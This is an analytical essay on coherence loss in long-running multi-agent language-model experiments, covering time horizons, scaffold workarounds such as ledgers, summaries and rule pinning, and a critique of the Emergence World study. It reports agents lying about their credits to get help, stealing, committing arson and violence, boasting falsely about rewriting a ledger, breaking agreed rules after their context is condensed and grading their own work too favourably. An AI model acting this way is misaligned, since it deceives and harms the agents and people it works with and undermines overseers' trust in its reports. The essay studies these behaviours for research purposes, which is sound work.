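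The first difficulty is that human time measures how hard a task is, not how many steps an agent takes. METR points out that agents often write code in one go where a person would work through several versions. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish METR's measure from a task's horizon, which they count in sequential decisions. An agent could finish a programming task that would take a person eight hours in fewer decisions than the 200 turns of the lab's game.

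Repeating a short task many times also doesn't make it a long one. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. In its long tasks, each step depends on what the worker has already tried. The lab's game can be either kind. If every prompt shows the stock and everything else that matters, a newcomer could take over in round 100 and play as well as anyone, so the game is close to 200 one-minute tasks. If an agent has to remember which neighbors broke their promises in round 30, the game is a single task of several hours. Two games with the same rules and number of rounds can therefore need very different horizons, depending on what the scaffold supplies.

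METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, and they involve no partners. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored lower when people judged the work as a whole. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work. In a social game, an agent has to interpret other agents that respond to its behavior, and one agent's error can end up in the others' memories.

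At the 50% horizon, an agent succeeds on only half of its attempts, which is far too few for a group of ten. If an agent's failure rate is constant, the length at which it succeeds 95% of the time is about one-fourteenth of its 50% horizon, a gap of nearly four doublings. An average success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR's GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model whose horizon matches the length of the lab's game may therefore still fail at that game every time.

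The lab can avoid the conversion by measuring the horizon in rounds of its own game. It could run two models released a year apart and record the round by which half of the agents no longer state the stock correctly. Suppose that round is 40 for the older model and 120 for the newer one. The horizon has tripled in 12 months, so it doubles every 7.6 months, and reaching round 200 would take another 5.6 months. But if the newer model's true figure is 90, the doubling time is 10.3 months and the wait is nearly 12 months. Two models are too few for a firm plan, especially since newer versions sometimes do worse, as Claude Opus 4.8 did at running a vending business. Four or five models would give a much better estimate, and each would need many games.

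### What the lab loses by waiting

The most immediate loss from waiting is the chance to compare newer models with older ones. When METR moved to its new tasks, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. It ran the new tasks on o1-preview and one early version of GPT-4 before their provider withdrew them. Its seven-month doubling time is still based on old-task figures for models before 2023 and new-task figures for later ones.

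Studies of dispositions face a serious problem when a provider withdraws a model. Suppose a lab finds this year that agents break 40% of their agreements in its game. Next year it improves the sandbox, runs a new model and finds that agents break 25%. Either the new model is more trustworthy or the new sandbox makes promises easier to keep. Running the old model in the new sandbox would show which, but the lab can do this only if the provider still offers the old model.

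A lab that wants to wait should run a small version of its study now, with the full-length game and a few models, and save every prompt, setting and log. It should include at least one open model, which it can store on its own machines and rerun whenever the sandbox changes. Simple scripted agents serve the same purpose and don't go out of date. Some agents in these runs will derail, but the results will give the lab a first data point for tracking how newer models compare.

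Waiting doesn't make the eventual findings more current, either. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some releases altogether. Academic work takes longer. The study of error incoherence by Hägele and colleagues, published in 2026, used leading models from summer 2025. If a year passes between a lab's runs and publication, the horizon of the best models will have grown about eightfold if it doubles every four months, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. A lab that starts 13 months later faces the same delay, so its results are just as old when they appear. Reporting the date of the runs and the exact model versions would at least let readers work out how old the results are.

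A study can be worth doing on equipment that soon becomes outdated. *Computational Asteroseismology*, which cites the 26-month rule, describes a specialized parallel computer that made its research method feasible. Soon after the machine was completed, processor speeds had quadrupled, and 16 newer processors could have matched all of it. Similarly, a lab that builds its sandbox and checks now can replace the models later, and will have found the faults in its design by then.

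Companies will keep deploying agents while the lab waits, and a 2028 result about more coherent models would come too late for anyone running today's models. Some long-run outcomes may also show up early. Akkil and colleagues ran five simulated worlds for 15 days with the same roles and starting conditions but different models, and the worlds visibly diverged within the first week. They ran only one world for each set of models, so they can't say how reliably the first week predicts the rest, but a lab could test that with today's agents.

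The horizon that experiments need tends to grow along with the horizon that models can handle. GovSim runs grew from 12 rounds to 120 within two years. Akkil and colleagues compare their 15-day run of a simulated society with the four hours of Project Sid, a 2024 experiment that placed agents in the game Minecraft. If the needed horizon doubles every D months and the horizon models can handle doubles every T months, the wait in months is log₂(needed/current) divided by (1/T − 1/D). With T at 4 and D at 12, a tenfold gap takes 20 months to close, compared with 13 if the needed horizon stayed fixed. If D is no longer than T, the gap never closes.

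Some of this growth comes from ambition. *Simulations* notes that records for the largest or longest simulation are short-lived and usually have limited scientific impact. The lab can set a fixed target length based on its research question. With two greedy agents, the lab's stock lasts until round 67, so a game of about 100 rounds is long enough to observe that collapse, however long other groups' games have become.

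### Projects that should still wait

Waiting makes the most sense for studies of dispositions that depend on an agent's own long memory, such as whether it still holds a betrayal from round 10 against its neighbor in round 190. If current agents have usually lost track by round 120, researchers can't observe this. Putting the neighbor's record in every prompt would keep the agents informed but remove the need to remember, which is part of what the study tests.

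Even then, waiting makes sense only if the gap is small. A fourfold increase takes two doublings, which means six months at the fastest of METR's three rates and 14 at the slowest. The lab can plan for that delay, and the result would still interest the same people. For a hundredfold increase, the estimates run from 19 to 47 months, which is too wide a range to schedule staff or funding around, so the lab would do better to choose a different question.

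A very large game is also worth postponing if a smaller one can show whether it would work. A game with 100 agents and 2,000 rounds has 200,000 turns, while a pilot with ten agents and 200 rounds has 2,000. If the agents in the pilot are already confused, the large game will mostly produce more confused play. The lab can prepare the large version and run it once the agents in the pilot are no longer confused.

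Other projects gain little from waiting. Tests with scripted agents don't need a language model. Studies of how today's agents fail and comparisons of how two current versions treat their competitors both require current models. Short games that current models can play without losing track can also start immediately, because waiting would only mean studying a different set of dispositions.

A lab that does wait should decide in advance how long it will wait, and check progress along the way. Suppose it needs a tenfold increase in the horizon and expects a doubling every four months, which means a wait of about 13 months. If the horizon in its own game has grown only by half after four months, the doubling time is closer to seven months and the total wait closer to 23. The lab should then decide again whether the question is worth the longer wait.

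## Working around the limits in today's experiments

A lab that doesn't wait for more coherent agents has to run its game with ones that sometimes lose track of what is happening. It can reduce the damage in several ways, but each changes what the experiment measures, and some go out of date much faster than others.

### Shorter runs

The simplest workaround is to end the game before agents usually get confused. This also saves money, because halving the length of the lab's game cuts the tokens each agent rereads by about three quarters.

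*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) tested whether cooperative norms emerge among agents prompted to be altruistic or selfish, with ten runs per condition and a cap of 50 rounds. The researchers chose the cap to limit costs, and because most populations in their preliminary runs had collapsed by about round 50. But they also measured survival time as an outcome, so a population that would have failed in round 60 counts the same as one that would have lasted 500 rounds. If a better model's groups survive past round 50, the cap will hide how much longer they last, so a lab should reconsider its cap whenever it changes the model.

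Short runs are long enough to study opening moves or how an agent responds to a single betrayal. They are too short to study slow norm formation, and they often miss rare mistakes by the whole group. In the river scenario of Yuan and colleagues, groups accidentally shared out the entire pool in about 2.4% of rounds. At that rate, 75% of 12-round runs would contain no such mistake, compared with 30% of 50-round runs.

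The lab can fit slow depletion into a short run by speeding up the simulated world. If its stock grew 20% a round instead of 5%, a shortfall would double in about four rounds instead of 14, and 54 rounds would cover as many doublings as 200 do now. But norms spread through conversation, which a faster-growing stock doesn't speed up. Better models will remove confusion as a reason for short runs, but cost will remain one.

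### Fresh starts between phases

The lab could instead split its 200 rounds into four phases of 50. Between phases, the scaffold would clear each agent's context window and restart it with a handoff note describing the game so far. Anthropic calls this a context reset and has used it for agents that build software over several hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context filled. Compaction, in which the same agent continues with a condensed history, did not fix this on its own, so Anthropic's engineers came to rely on resets.

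This workaround soon became unnecessary for Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly lacked the habit, so Anthropic dropped the resets, which *Scaling Managed Agents* describes as "dead weight" by then. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into short sprints, but it kept a separate planning agent because the builder still attempted too little without one. These are one company's reports on its own models in coding tasks, so the lab shouldn't assume its agents can do without resets too. It can, however, copy the method of removing one part of the scaffold at a time. This worked better than removing many parts at once, which made the results worse and left the engineer unsure which parts had mattered.

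*Beyond pass@1* argues for restarts with a flawed calculation. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of short tasks and 79.8% of the longest ones, and the paper treats the 13-point difference as the gain from splitting a long task into short segments. But if a task has four segments and all of them must succeed, the chance of success is 0.929⁴, or 74.5%, which is lower than the 79.8% without splitting. Splitting helps if something checks each segment and the agent can redo a failed one. In a cooperation game, the lab can correct a handoff note, but it can't redo a phase without erasing events that other agents have already reacted to.

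Splitting an experiment into phases suits research into what a group passes on, such as whether agents still follow a written rule they have no record of agreeing to. It is a poor way to study grudges and loyalty, because a betrayal in round 10 can influence round 190 only if three handoff notes in a row mention it. If each note has an 80% chance of doing so, the information reaches round 190 about half the time. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work when asked to grade it, so an agent's note about its own conduct may be too favorable, and the sandbox should write the factual part.

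### An external record of the game state

The sandbox always tracks the true stock and can print it in every prompt. Notes that the agent keeps for itself, like those that Andon Labs added to the scaffold in Vending-Bench 2, are less reliable because the agent can write down something false or fail to write anything.

*Beyond pass@1* also tested notes of this kind. Ten open models each attempted 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, three times with a plain loop and three times with a scratchpad, completing 23,392 attempts in total. The scaffold copied everything an agent had saved in the scratchpad into each later prompt. On tasks that would take a person at least half an hour, no model did better with the scratchpad. The average score for work completed, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.05, and Kimi K2.5's fell by 0.14.

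The paper's conclusion that memory scaffolds "universally hurt" is too strong, because it counts four of the ten models as unaffected and labels a drop of 0.03 "neutral" for DeepSeek V3 but "hurts" for two other models. Scores probably drop because saving a note uses one of a limited number of steps and the growing list of notes takes up context. A one-line ledger written by the sandbox avoids both problems.

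Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Beyond Memory* with a record that the scaffold checks. After each action, the agent updates a structured list of objects, their states and relations, and what it still needs to find out or do. A checker looks for contradictions, such as a microwave listed as both open and closed, and for entries that conflict with the agent's observations. The agent then revises the list before acting on it. If the same items stay unresolved while the agent makes no progress or keeps returning to earlier states, the scaffold steers it away from the repeated action or requires new evidence. This method beat the others on all four benchmarks with all three models tested. Its largest relative gain over the best alternative was 37.89%, on a diagnosis benchmark.

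Those tasks involved no partners. The lab might want a checker for things the sandbox doesn't record, such as who promised what to whom, but it doesn't need one for the stock.

Giving agents a stock ledger lets researchers study how agents treat each other when they are well informed, but not whether agents keep their own accounts or notice overdrawing by themselves. A ledger that also lists each agent's past conduct can change how agents behave, since they often cooperate less when they see more history. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, two agents running on Llama 4 Scout played a trust game in which one saw 80 past rounds and the other saw two. The agent with the longer history cooperated 28 percentage points less often. Longer histories can also make results less stable. In the game about paying into a common pot, the standard deviation of that model's cooperation rate rose from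 0.2 points with two visible rounds to 24 points with 80, although each figure comes from only three runs.

Better models will probably make a stock ledger unnecessary. But a ledger takes so little effort to keep that the lab has little reason to remove it, unless the lab wants to measure how well agents track the stock themselves.

### Summaries of past context

Each round of the lab's game adds about 1,500 tokens to an agent's history. If the scaffold summarizes that history whenever it reaches 100,000 tokens, it does so about every 67 rounds, so a rule agreed in round 5 reaches the final rounds only if two successive summaries include it.

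Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often rules get lost this way. (This is a different Chen from the one who led the survey *The Horizon Gap*.) Each test is a session with a single agent, in which an early message states a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of ordinary work, the agent gets a request that it would normally fulfill by breaking the rule. The request contains all the necessary data, so an agent that refuses isn't doing so for lack of information. A program checks the agent's final action for a violation.

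Chen tested nine rules on seven models, three times per condition, so each percentage in the table comes from 27 sessions. As long as the full history was in the context, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions on average. When they were given no rule, they took the action it would have forbidden in 47%.

| Model | Violations with no rule | Violations after the scaffold condensed the history |
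|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |

Chen's suggestion that condensing a rule away can be worse than never stating it rests on DeepSeek's rate rising above its no-rule rate, but that gap, 16 sessions out of 27 against 10, could easily be chance. The average rise from 0% to 30% is much better supported, and a larger test with five of the models found an average rise of 37 points (confidence interval 31 to 43).

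Chen tested GLM-5.1 to see whether the length of the session, rather than the missing rule, could have caused the violations. The model never broke a visible rule, even in a long, uncondensed history. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that left it out, and 0% of the time when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Across the main sessions, a language model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. The violation rate was 0% in the 90 sessions whose summaries kept the rule and 38% in the 315 whose summaries didn't, though these counts include sessions in which Chen had planted text to disrupt the summary.

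Chen also had each of three models act on summaries written by the others. With summaries by GLM-5.1, all three broke the rule in 7% to 13% of sessions. With summaries by DeepSeek or Claude, they broke it in 33% to 93%, and GLM itself broke it in up to 53%. Each combination had only 15 sessions, but the pattern indicates that GLM's good record in the table comes from its summaries, not from a greater tendency to follow rules.

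Several details of the setup affect how much gets lost:

- Rules specific to an organization, such as a spending limit, suffered far more than general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Violations rose by 50 points for the first kind and 6 for the second, which models often respect without being told.
- Rules in the system message, which scaffolds usually preserve, lost nothing. The rise was 50 points for rules in a user's message and 45 for rules in a memory entry.
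- When Chen cut the length of the summary from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.
- Repeating the compaction four times raised violations from 0% to 78%.

Nearly all of these limits affect experiments on rule-keeping. Suppose the lab's agents agree in round 5 that nobody will take more than five units. That rule is specific to the group, exists only in conversation, and is old by the time the scaffold writes its first summary. If an agent takes seven units in round 90, the log shows a broken agreement, even though the agreement may have been missing from the agent's prompt. If each of ten agents independently broke the rule at Chen's average rate of 30%, at least one would break it in 97% of games. The real figure could be lower, because Chen deliberately made the summaries short and then asked directly for the forbidden action.

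A summary can also drop old betrayals and make agents look more forgiving, so the lab can't correct for compaction by assuming that its results are too pessimistic. It has to save the exact prompt for every turn and check whether the agreement was included. A violation is evidence about an agent's disposition if the agreement was in the prompt, and is better counted as coherence loss if it wasn't.

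Chen's remedy is to pin the rule, so that the scaffold keeps it out of the summary and reinserts it word for word after each compaction. This took about 47 tokens and cut violations to 0% for all seven models. It did not make agents overcautious, since they still completed 99% of permitted actions. In the lab's game, pinning the agreement would allow a clean test of whether agents keep a promise they can see, but the lab could no longer test whether they remember it. The sandbox would also have to update the pinned text whenever the group changes its rule. Pinning requires a rule that someone can quote, so it can't protect a habit of restraint that the agents never put into words.

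Larger context windows will make summaries less frequent, but longer games will offset this. Chen considers the loss of rules in summaries a property of the scaffold, which stronger models fix only if their summaries keep the rules. The lab can at least make the loss reversible by keeping a complete log of events outside the context window, as *Scaling Managed Agents* recommends, so that the scaffold can fetch any earlier passage.

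### Stronger models for every agent

Running every agent on the best available model makes confusion rarer, but the study then covers only that model's dispositions. Under the sorting rule, those need a new test with each version. Using one model also removes differences between agents. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* uses one model per group to avoid such differences, because unequal capability might by itself create leadership, deference or exploitation. That suits a study of how relationships affect agents, but a lab studying whether strong agents exploit weak ones needs a mixed group.

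Chen's results suggest the cheaper option of using a better model only for the summaries. The lab would have to choose that model by testing whether the agreement survives its summaries, because a model's overall strength is a poor guide. In Chen's comparison, agents broke rules much more often with summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6 than with summaries by GLM-5.1.

This workaround expires by itself, because today's strongest model will be ordinary in a year.

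### Discarding derailed runs

Discarding games in which an agent derailed biases the sample toward peaceful groups if conflict makes derailment more likely. Suppose a lab runs 100 games and conflict breaks out in 50 of them. Quarrels produce long messages and more compactions, so agents derail in 60% of those games and in 20% of the peaceful ones. The lab keeps 20 games with conflict and 40 without, and reports that conflict occurs in a third of groups when the true figure is half.

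The discarded games also limit what the lab can claim. If it knows nothing about them, between none and all 40 could have involved conflict, so the true share lies between 20% and 60%. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting one third. If an agent derails only in round 150, the lab can still use the first 149 rounds to study early play.

A lab's test for derailed agents affects which runs it keeps. *Beyond pass@1* flags a meltdown when an agent's last five tool calls become too varied. By my arithmetic, the threshold is about four different tools in five calls, which an agent may well use when it is working hard. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19% on the longest tasks, while most weak models had none. The measure would also miss an agent that repeatedly calls the same tool. A lab that used it to discard runs would lose some of its most enterprising agents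 and keep some that were stuck. Comparing each agent's stated stock with its true stock is safer, and the lab should set the cutoff before it sees how the games end.

Some runs are lost for technical reasons. In a trial for the same study, three models on free accounts hit their daily limits after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones, which inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%. The researchers recommend reporting the share of planned runs that finished without a technical failure. Better models will mean fewer derailed runs, but they won't affect account limits, and a lab will still have to explain every game it leaves out.

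### Two designs for the lab's game

The lab can use the stock ledger to measure how much coherence loss affects its results. In one design, every prompt ends with a line from the sandbox that gives the round, the stock and the agent's own last move. In the other, that line gives irrelevant information of the same length, such as the weather. Both designs use the same model, settings, summarizer and number of visible past rounds, and both pin any agreement the agents reach.

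Agents in both designs also learn the starting stock, the growth rate and each round's total withdrawals and returns, and they have a calculator. An agent that keeps perfect track can therefore work out everything in the ledger. If the ledger contained anything more, any difference in results between the designs would partly reflect the extra information.

To find out what an agent believes, the lab can copy its state, ask the copy how large the stock is, and then delete the copy. Asking the agent itself would add the answer to its history, which might help it keep track of the stock and so shrink the difference the lab is trying to measure.

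Suppose the stock collapses in 24 of 40 games without the ledger and in 10 of 40 with it. The ledger then prevents 14 collapses, but better coherence may not explain all of them, because a line about the stock in every prompt may also remind agents to be careful. If the designs already differ in round 3, before agents have had time to lose track, the reminder is probably contributing. A gap that opens later, as agents' stated figures drift from the true ones, suggests coherence loss.

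The lab can test this more directly by branching a game. It saves a game without the ledger at a turn where an agent says the stock is 900 when it is 400. It then continues the game many times, adding the true stock to the prompt in half the copies and the weather in the other half. If the agent takes less only when it sees the true stock, the false figure was causing it to overdraw. Chen ran the same kind of test by restoring the missing rule to a summary. The lab should also branch at turns where the agent has the right figure. If adding the true stock reduces withdrawals there too, it works as a reminder.

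The 10 collapses that happened with the ledger can't be due to agents losing track of the stock, unless the agents ignored the ledger. They could still be due to selfishness, poor planning or confusion about something else, such as a neighbor's promise.

Running both designs again on a later model shows what has changed. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Collapses with ledger | Collapses without ledger | Likely reading |
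|---|---|---|---|
| Today's model | 10 of 40 | 24 of 40 | Losing track costs up to 14 games |
| Later model A | 10 of 40 | 12 of 40 | Tracks the stock better, treats it much the same |
| Later model B | 2 of 40 | 16 of 40 | More restrained, tracks the stock no better |

A lab with only the version without the ledger would see improvement in both later models and could not tell them apart.

Small samples would make these readings less certain. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, made a similar comparison in a long game by switching parts of an agent's memory on and off. The agent won three of ten games without any memory store and six of ten after they added a layer of strategic skills. If the layer had no effect, a difference at least that large would still appear about 37% of the time. The lab would need about 42 games per design to have an 80% chance of detecting a true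 difference between win rates of 30% and 60%.

Cheng and colleagues' release is a good model for what to publish. It includes 298 completed games labeled by condition, the prompts, frozen copies of the agent's memory and the analysis scripts. Someone who wants to reuse the lab's result with a later model would also need:

- the exact model version, its reasoning setting and the dates of the runs;
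- the model that wrote the summaries, the length at which the scaffold condensed the history, the word limit and the number of compactions in each game;
- where each rule appeared (system message, pinned text or conversation) and how many past rounds agents could see;
- each agent's stated stock beside the true stock, turn by turn;
- the number of games that the lab planned, finished and discarded, with the reason for each loss.

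If a paper leaves out any of the summary settings, a later lab that sees fewer broken agreements won't know whether the new model keeps agreements more often or just had them in its prompt more often.

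## Studying coherence loss as a risk of deployed agents

Printing the true stock in every prompt gives researchers cleaner data about how agents treat each other, but it also keeps them from observing what agents do when they lose track of it. A company that leaves a group of agents running for months needs to know this, because it may have no accurate record to show them and probably has nobody checking each agent's beliefs against the facts.

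The case for studying coherence loss directly rests on three claims about deployed groups of agents: they often use cheaper or older models than the best available, they mix models from different vendors, and they run longer than any test. Akkil and colleagues make the last two claims without giving usage figures. Other sources provide good evidence for long runs, partial evidence for the use of cheaper models, and little evidence for mixing.

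### What deployed agents run on, and for how long

Andon Labs has put agents in charge of several real businesses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the machine had been running for about a year by June 2026. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes another Andon Labs experiment, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each ran a station, starting with the same prompt and $20. The radio experiment lasted about twelve times as long as Emergence World, which ran for 15 days.

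Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began as the best of the four hosts, in Andon Labs' judgment, but after 96 hours it started pairing historical disasters with ironic songs. A three-day test would have ranked it first. Better models still need long tests. An agent that acts every three minutes, or 480 times a day, would derail about once every 21 days at the lower of the two rates used earlier, 0.01% per turn. Nearly half of 15-day tests would end before it derailed.

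The evidence that operators choose cheap models is indirect. Akkil and colleagues picked low-cost models because their experiment needed ten agents to work for days with more than 120 tools, and an operator running a similar group would face that bill every two weeks. According to its *Safety Report* (2025), Andon Labs had used six models on its seven vending machines by August 2025, including a small open model from OpenAI. One of the company's radio stations first ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model.

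But Andon Labs also replaces models quickly. Its café in Stockholm used Gemini when AP's *The barista is human* (2026) described it in May, and GPT-5.5 when Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) described it in June. Andon Labs is not a typical operator, because its business is testing models, and a firm that has built a working process around a model may keep it for years. A survey of operators would be much better evidence than these cases.

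The six models on seven machines vary between sites, but agents at one site often share a model. In the office shop that Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes, the shopkeeper and its AI chief executive ran on the same version of Claude. Groups that mix models are probably more common where one company's agents deal with another's, and there neither operator chooses the mixture or sees the whole record. Akkil and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied such groups, so their mixed world is useful even though nobody knows how many real groups resemble it.

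### Ten agents in Emergence World

Each of the ten agents has a name and a role, such as risk researcher or conflict mediator, in a town of more than 40 places. Their energy falls constantly, and recharging costs credits. Every agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its work at a regular grant meeting, where the others vote on who deserves them. Agents can also give credits to each other or steal them. A proposal passes with the support of 70% of the agents and can add a law or remove an agent from the world. An agent dies only if its energy reaches zero or a vote removes it.

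The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Akkil and colleagues state prohibitions in a constitution, in the system prompt and in the descriptions of individual tools, but they still give agents tools for punching, stealing and burning buildings, to see which agents use them. The scaffold also includes the agent's energy, credit balance, location and a list of the other residents in every prompt. These lines serve the same purpose as the stock ledger in the lab's game, so an agent that runs out of energy has been shown its energy level.

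Four of the worlds each used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The mixed world had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Akkil and colleagues scored every world on 11 measures, including survival, votes, successful crimes and public writing. To find lies, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 logged actions and flag suspicious ones. They then checked the flags against the record of credit transfers and other logs. The violation rates in the table are shares of all agent actions.

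| World | Agents alive at the end | Violation rate alone | Rate of the same model in the mixed world | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 0.04% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0.4% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | – | – | 12 |

### Confusion or character

The Grok world is the easiest to classify. Within about an hour of the first punch, one agent had robbed another, and the victim called it a thief and demanded double the money back. By the end of the first day, five agents had broken the rules. The agents' messages matched what had happened to them, so their violence seems to come from disposition rather than confusion. The prompt may have encouraged the violence, because it lists punching and intimidation as ways to gain influence before adding that violence is criminal, and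 it tells the conflict mediator to use physical confrontations. But the Claude agents received the same text and committed no crimes.

It is less clear why the Grok agents died. They may have spent their time fighting instead of earning credits, which would make the deaths a side effect of their dispositions. Akkil and colleagues give no cause of death for individual agents.

Akkil and colleagues describe the Gemini world as "shared hallucination with sustained conflict". Its agents talked a great deal and built elaborate stories that had no basis in the logged state of the town, while crimes accumulated throughout the run. If the agents believed the stories, the whole group had lost coherence. But all ten survived for 15 days, so they must have kept track of their energy and credits reasonably well.

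An agent that tells a false story may believe it, be bluffing or be playing a part. Of the 16 statements flagged as deceptive in the Gemini world, five were confirmed false from the logs, three turned out not to be deception, and the other eight could not be settled from the records. One unsettled claim, from either this world or the mixed one, was a boast about having rewritten the credit ledger, which no tool allows. The lab could investigate such a claim by copying the agent's state and asking the copy what the ledger says. If the copy gives the true balance, the agent was bluffing or acting, but if it plans its spending around the false figure, the agent has lost track of its real balance.

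In the Claude world, agents repeatedly told their neighbors that they had no credits left, would soon shut down and needed one credit, while the ledger showed they had credits to spend. The prompt gave the correct balance, so most of these claims are lies by the standard Andon Labs uses for false prices. An agent could still repeat an old balance if it received credits in the middle of a turn. Akkil and colleagues ruled this out for one Grok agent, which held about 15 credits and kept asking for help over a long period, but they do not report the same check for each Claude case.

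The count of 18 also overstates the number of separate decisions to lie, because a claim that an agent sends to five neighbors counts five times. The Claude world's 29 flagged actions came from only about six episodes, and 11 of those actions came from two experiments, openly declared by the agents, in spreading false claims. The Grok world's four confirmed deceptions came from a population that lasted only a few days, so the two worlds' daily rates are closer than their totals.

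A confirmed deception only means that the claim was false. In the mixed world, one agent announced "1 CC sent" two seconds after its transfer had failed for lack of credits. Akkil and colleagues count this as deception, but the agent may not have taken in the error message, in which case a study of coherence would count the false claim as a slip.

The Claude agents passed laws almost unanimously, with 98% of 332 votes in favor. This looks like the excessive agreeableness that Park and colleagues saw in 2023, but the voting rule may explain part of the near-unanimity. The 58 proposals received 5.7 votes each on average, and a proposal passed automatically once it had six votes besides the proposer's own, so up to three opponents could have arrived too late to vote against each law.

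### Why the GPT-5-mini agents died

The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes and told no confirmed lies, but none of them was alive at the end. Their activity stopped about halfway through the run. They submitted proposals but never voted on any, so lack of energy must have killed all ten. They declared only one of 90 possible relationships. Akkil and colleagues call this "dysfunction without governance", but in their rubric that label applies only to worlds whose population is intact. The world also meets the rubric's definition of collapse, which requires that fewer than half the agents remain before the end.

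Coherence loss is a decline during the run, and there is little sign of one in this record. Agents that never voted had no habit of voting to lose. They also didn't lose track of their energy, because the scaffold showed it on every turn with a warning that they would die at zero, and added an emergency notice when it ran low. Limited ability seems a more likely explanation. Agents could vote only inside the town hall, could pitch only at another landmark, and needed evidence of their work, such as a blog post, a code log or a change to a building, to qualify for a grant. Fewer than a quarter of the town's buildings had visits from three or more agents, so the group may never have discovered how to earn a living.

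The deaths could have other explanations. If an agent had credits but let its energy run out, it failed to act consistently on its goals, which coherence also requires. If an agent asked for credits and got none, that would suggest its neighbors' dispositions played a part. A lab should be able to distinguish these cases from the published logs, without running the world again, by checking each agent's credit balance in its last turns, whether it tried to recharge and whether it asked for help. The rules alone can't have caused the deaths, since the Claude and Gemini agents all survived under the same rules.

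### What changed in mixed company

Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in a world of only Grok agents and in 0.4% in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues use the term normative drift for an agent's conduct coming to depend on the norms of those around it, and suggest that a mostly peaceful majority restrained the Grok agents. This fits the figures, but three Grok agents in one world are weak evidence, and other differences between the two worlds could also explain the lower rate.

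The Claude agents moved in the other direction, though only slightly. One of them, Kade, committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world. In the mixed world it committed three in 4,122 actions, all in one episode. After a Gemini agent called Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade responded with a threat and two thefts. Its message to Flora listed the fires. Like the lab's retaliating agent, Kade apparently understood its situation and changed its strategy. The numbers alone would be weak evidence of a change, because an agent with Kade's mixed-world violation rate would have about a one-in-four chance of committing none in 1,826 actions.

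Akkil and colleagues conclude that violation rates depend on the model rather than the role. But the three Gemini agents in the mixed world had rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, a thirteenfold spread within one model. Two of the three committed 91% of the violations in that world. If Gemini had been given a different pair of roles, the study might have reported far fewer violations.

The clearest case of shared confusion also comes from the mixed world. After several agents had died, the survivors voted to create a new resident called Lux. The town's record marked the proposal as carried out, but Lux never appeared on the list of residents. The survivors spent several days preparing for the arrival, passed a welcome protocol and published a welcome letter. Akkil and colleagues list an agent's claim about Lux among three confirmed cases of misinformation, but an agent that relied on the town's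 record would have been mistaken, not lying. The error began in the environment, and a more capable model might also have believed the record unless it checked the list of residents.

Some agents kept track of long projects despite the disorder around them. On day 12, the other Claude agent in the mixed world published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions. The analysis cited four earlier papers from inside the world and recorded predictions to check later. Nobody has verified its statistics, but the citations suggest that the agent could follow a line of work for many days.

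### How much weight Emergence World can bear

Akkil and colleagues report figures from one representative run per world. They ran each configuration several times and say the broad outcomes were consistent, but readers can't see how much the number of survivors varied. They make no statistical claims about which model is better.

The models also differed more than "low-cost" suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is not Anthropic's smallest kind of model, while the Grok version answered without reasoning first. Claude's better survival may therefore reflect a stronger model, a different vendor or both. Akkil and colleagues did not test flagship models, which might behave differently, but this limit makes the study more relevant to an operator who plans to use cheap models.

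The deception counts in particular depend on a model's judgment. The flagging model wrongly flagged agents that had truthfully reported thefts, and the audit confirmed only 12 of its 28 flags in the mixed world. It also missed an unknown number of lies, because it received at most 300 characters of each action's details and judged actions in batches of 50. It may have been more lenient in the Gemini world, where the agents ran on a model from its own family. The researchers themselves chose the summary label for each world.

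Some of the published counts disagree. A table in the paper lists 28 arsons by Flora, while an appendix lists 56. The paper reports 12 confirmed deceptions in the mixed world, but it attributes ten of them to Gemini agents and counts all three flags against Grok agents as confirmed, which makes 13. A lab that wants exact rates should recompute them from the logs.

The logs also weaken one of the study's main suggestions, that a deployment's first week may predict how it will end. In the Claude world, the flagging model found nothing for the first nine days. Every confirmed deception came later, so an operator who certified the group after a week would have missed its most common form of misconduct.

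### The 42% in Agent Drift

The claim that agent drift cuts task success by 42% comes from Rath, who reports a projected fall from 87.3% to 50.6%. That is a drop of 36.7 percentage points, or 42% of the starting value.

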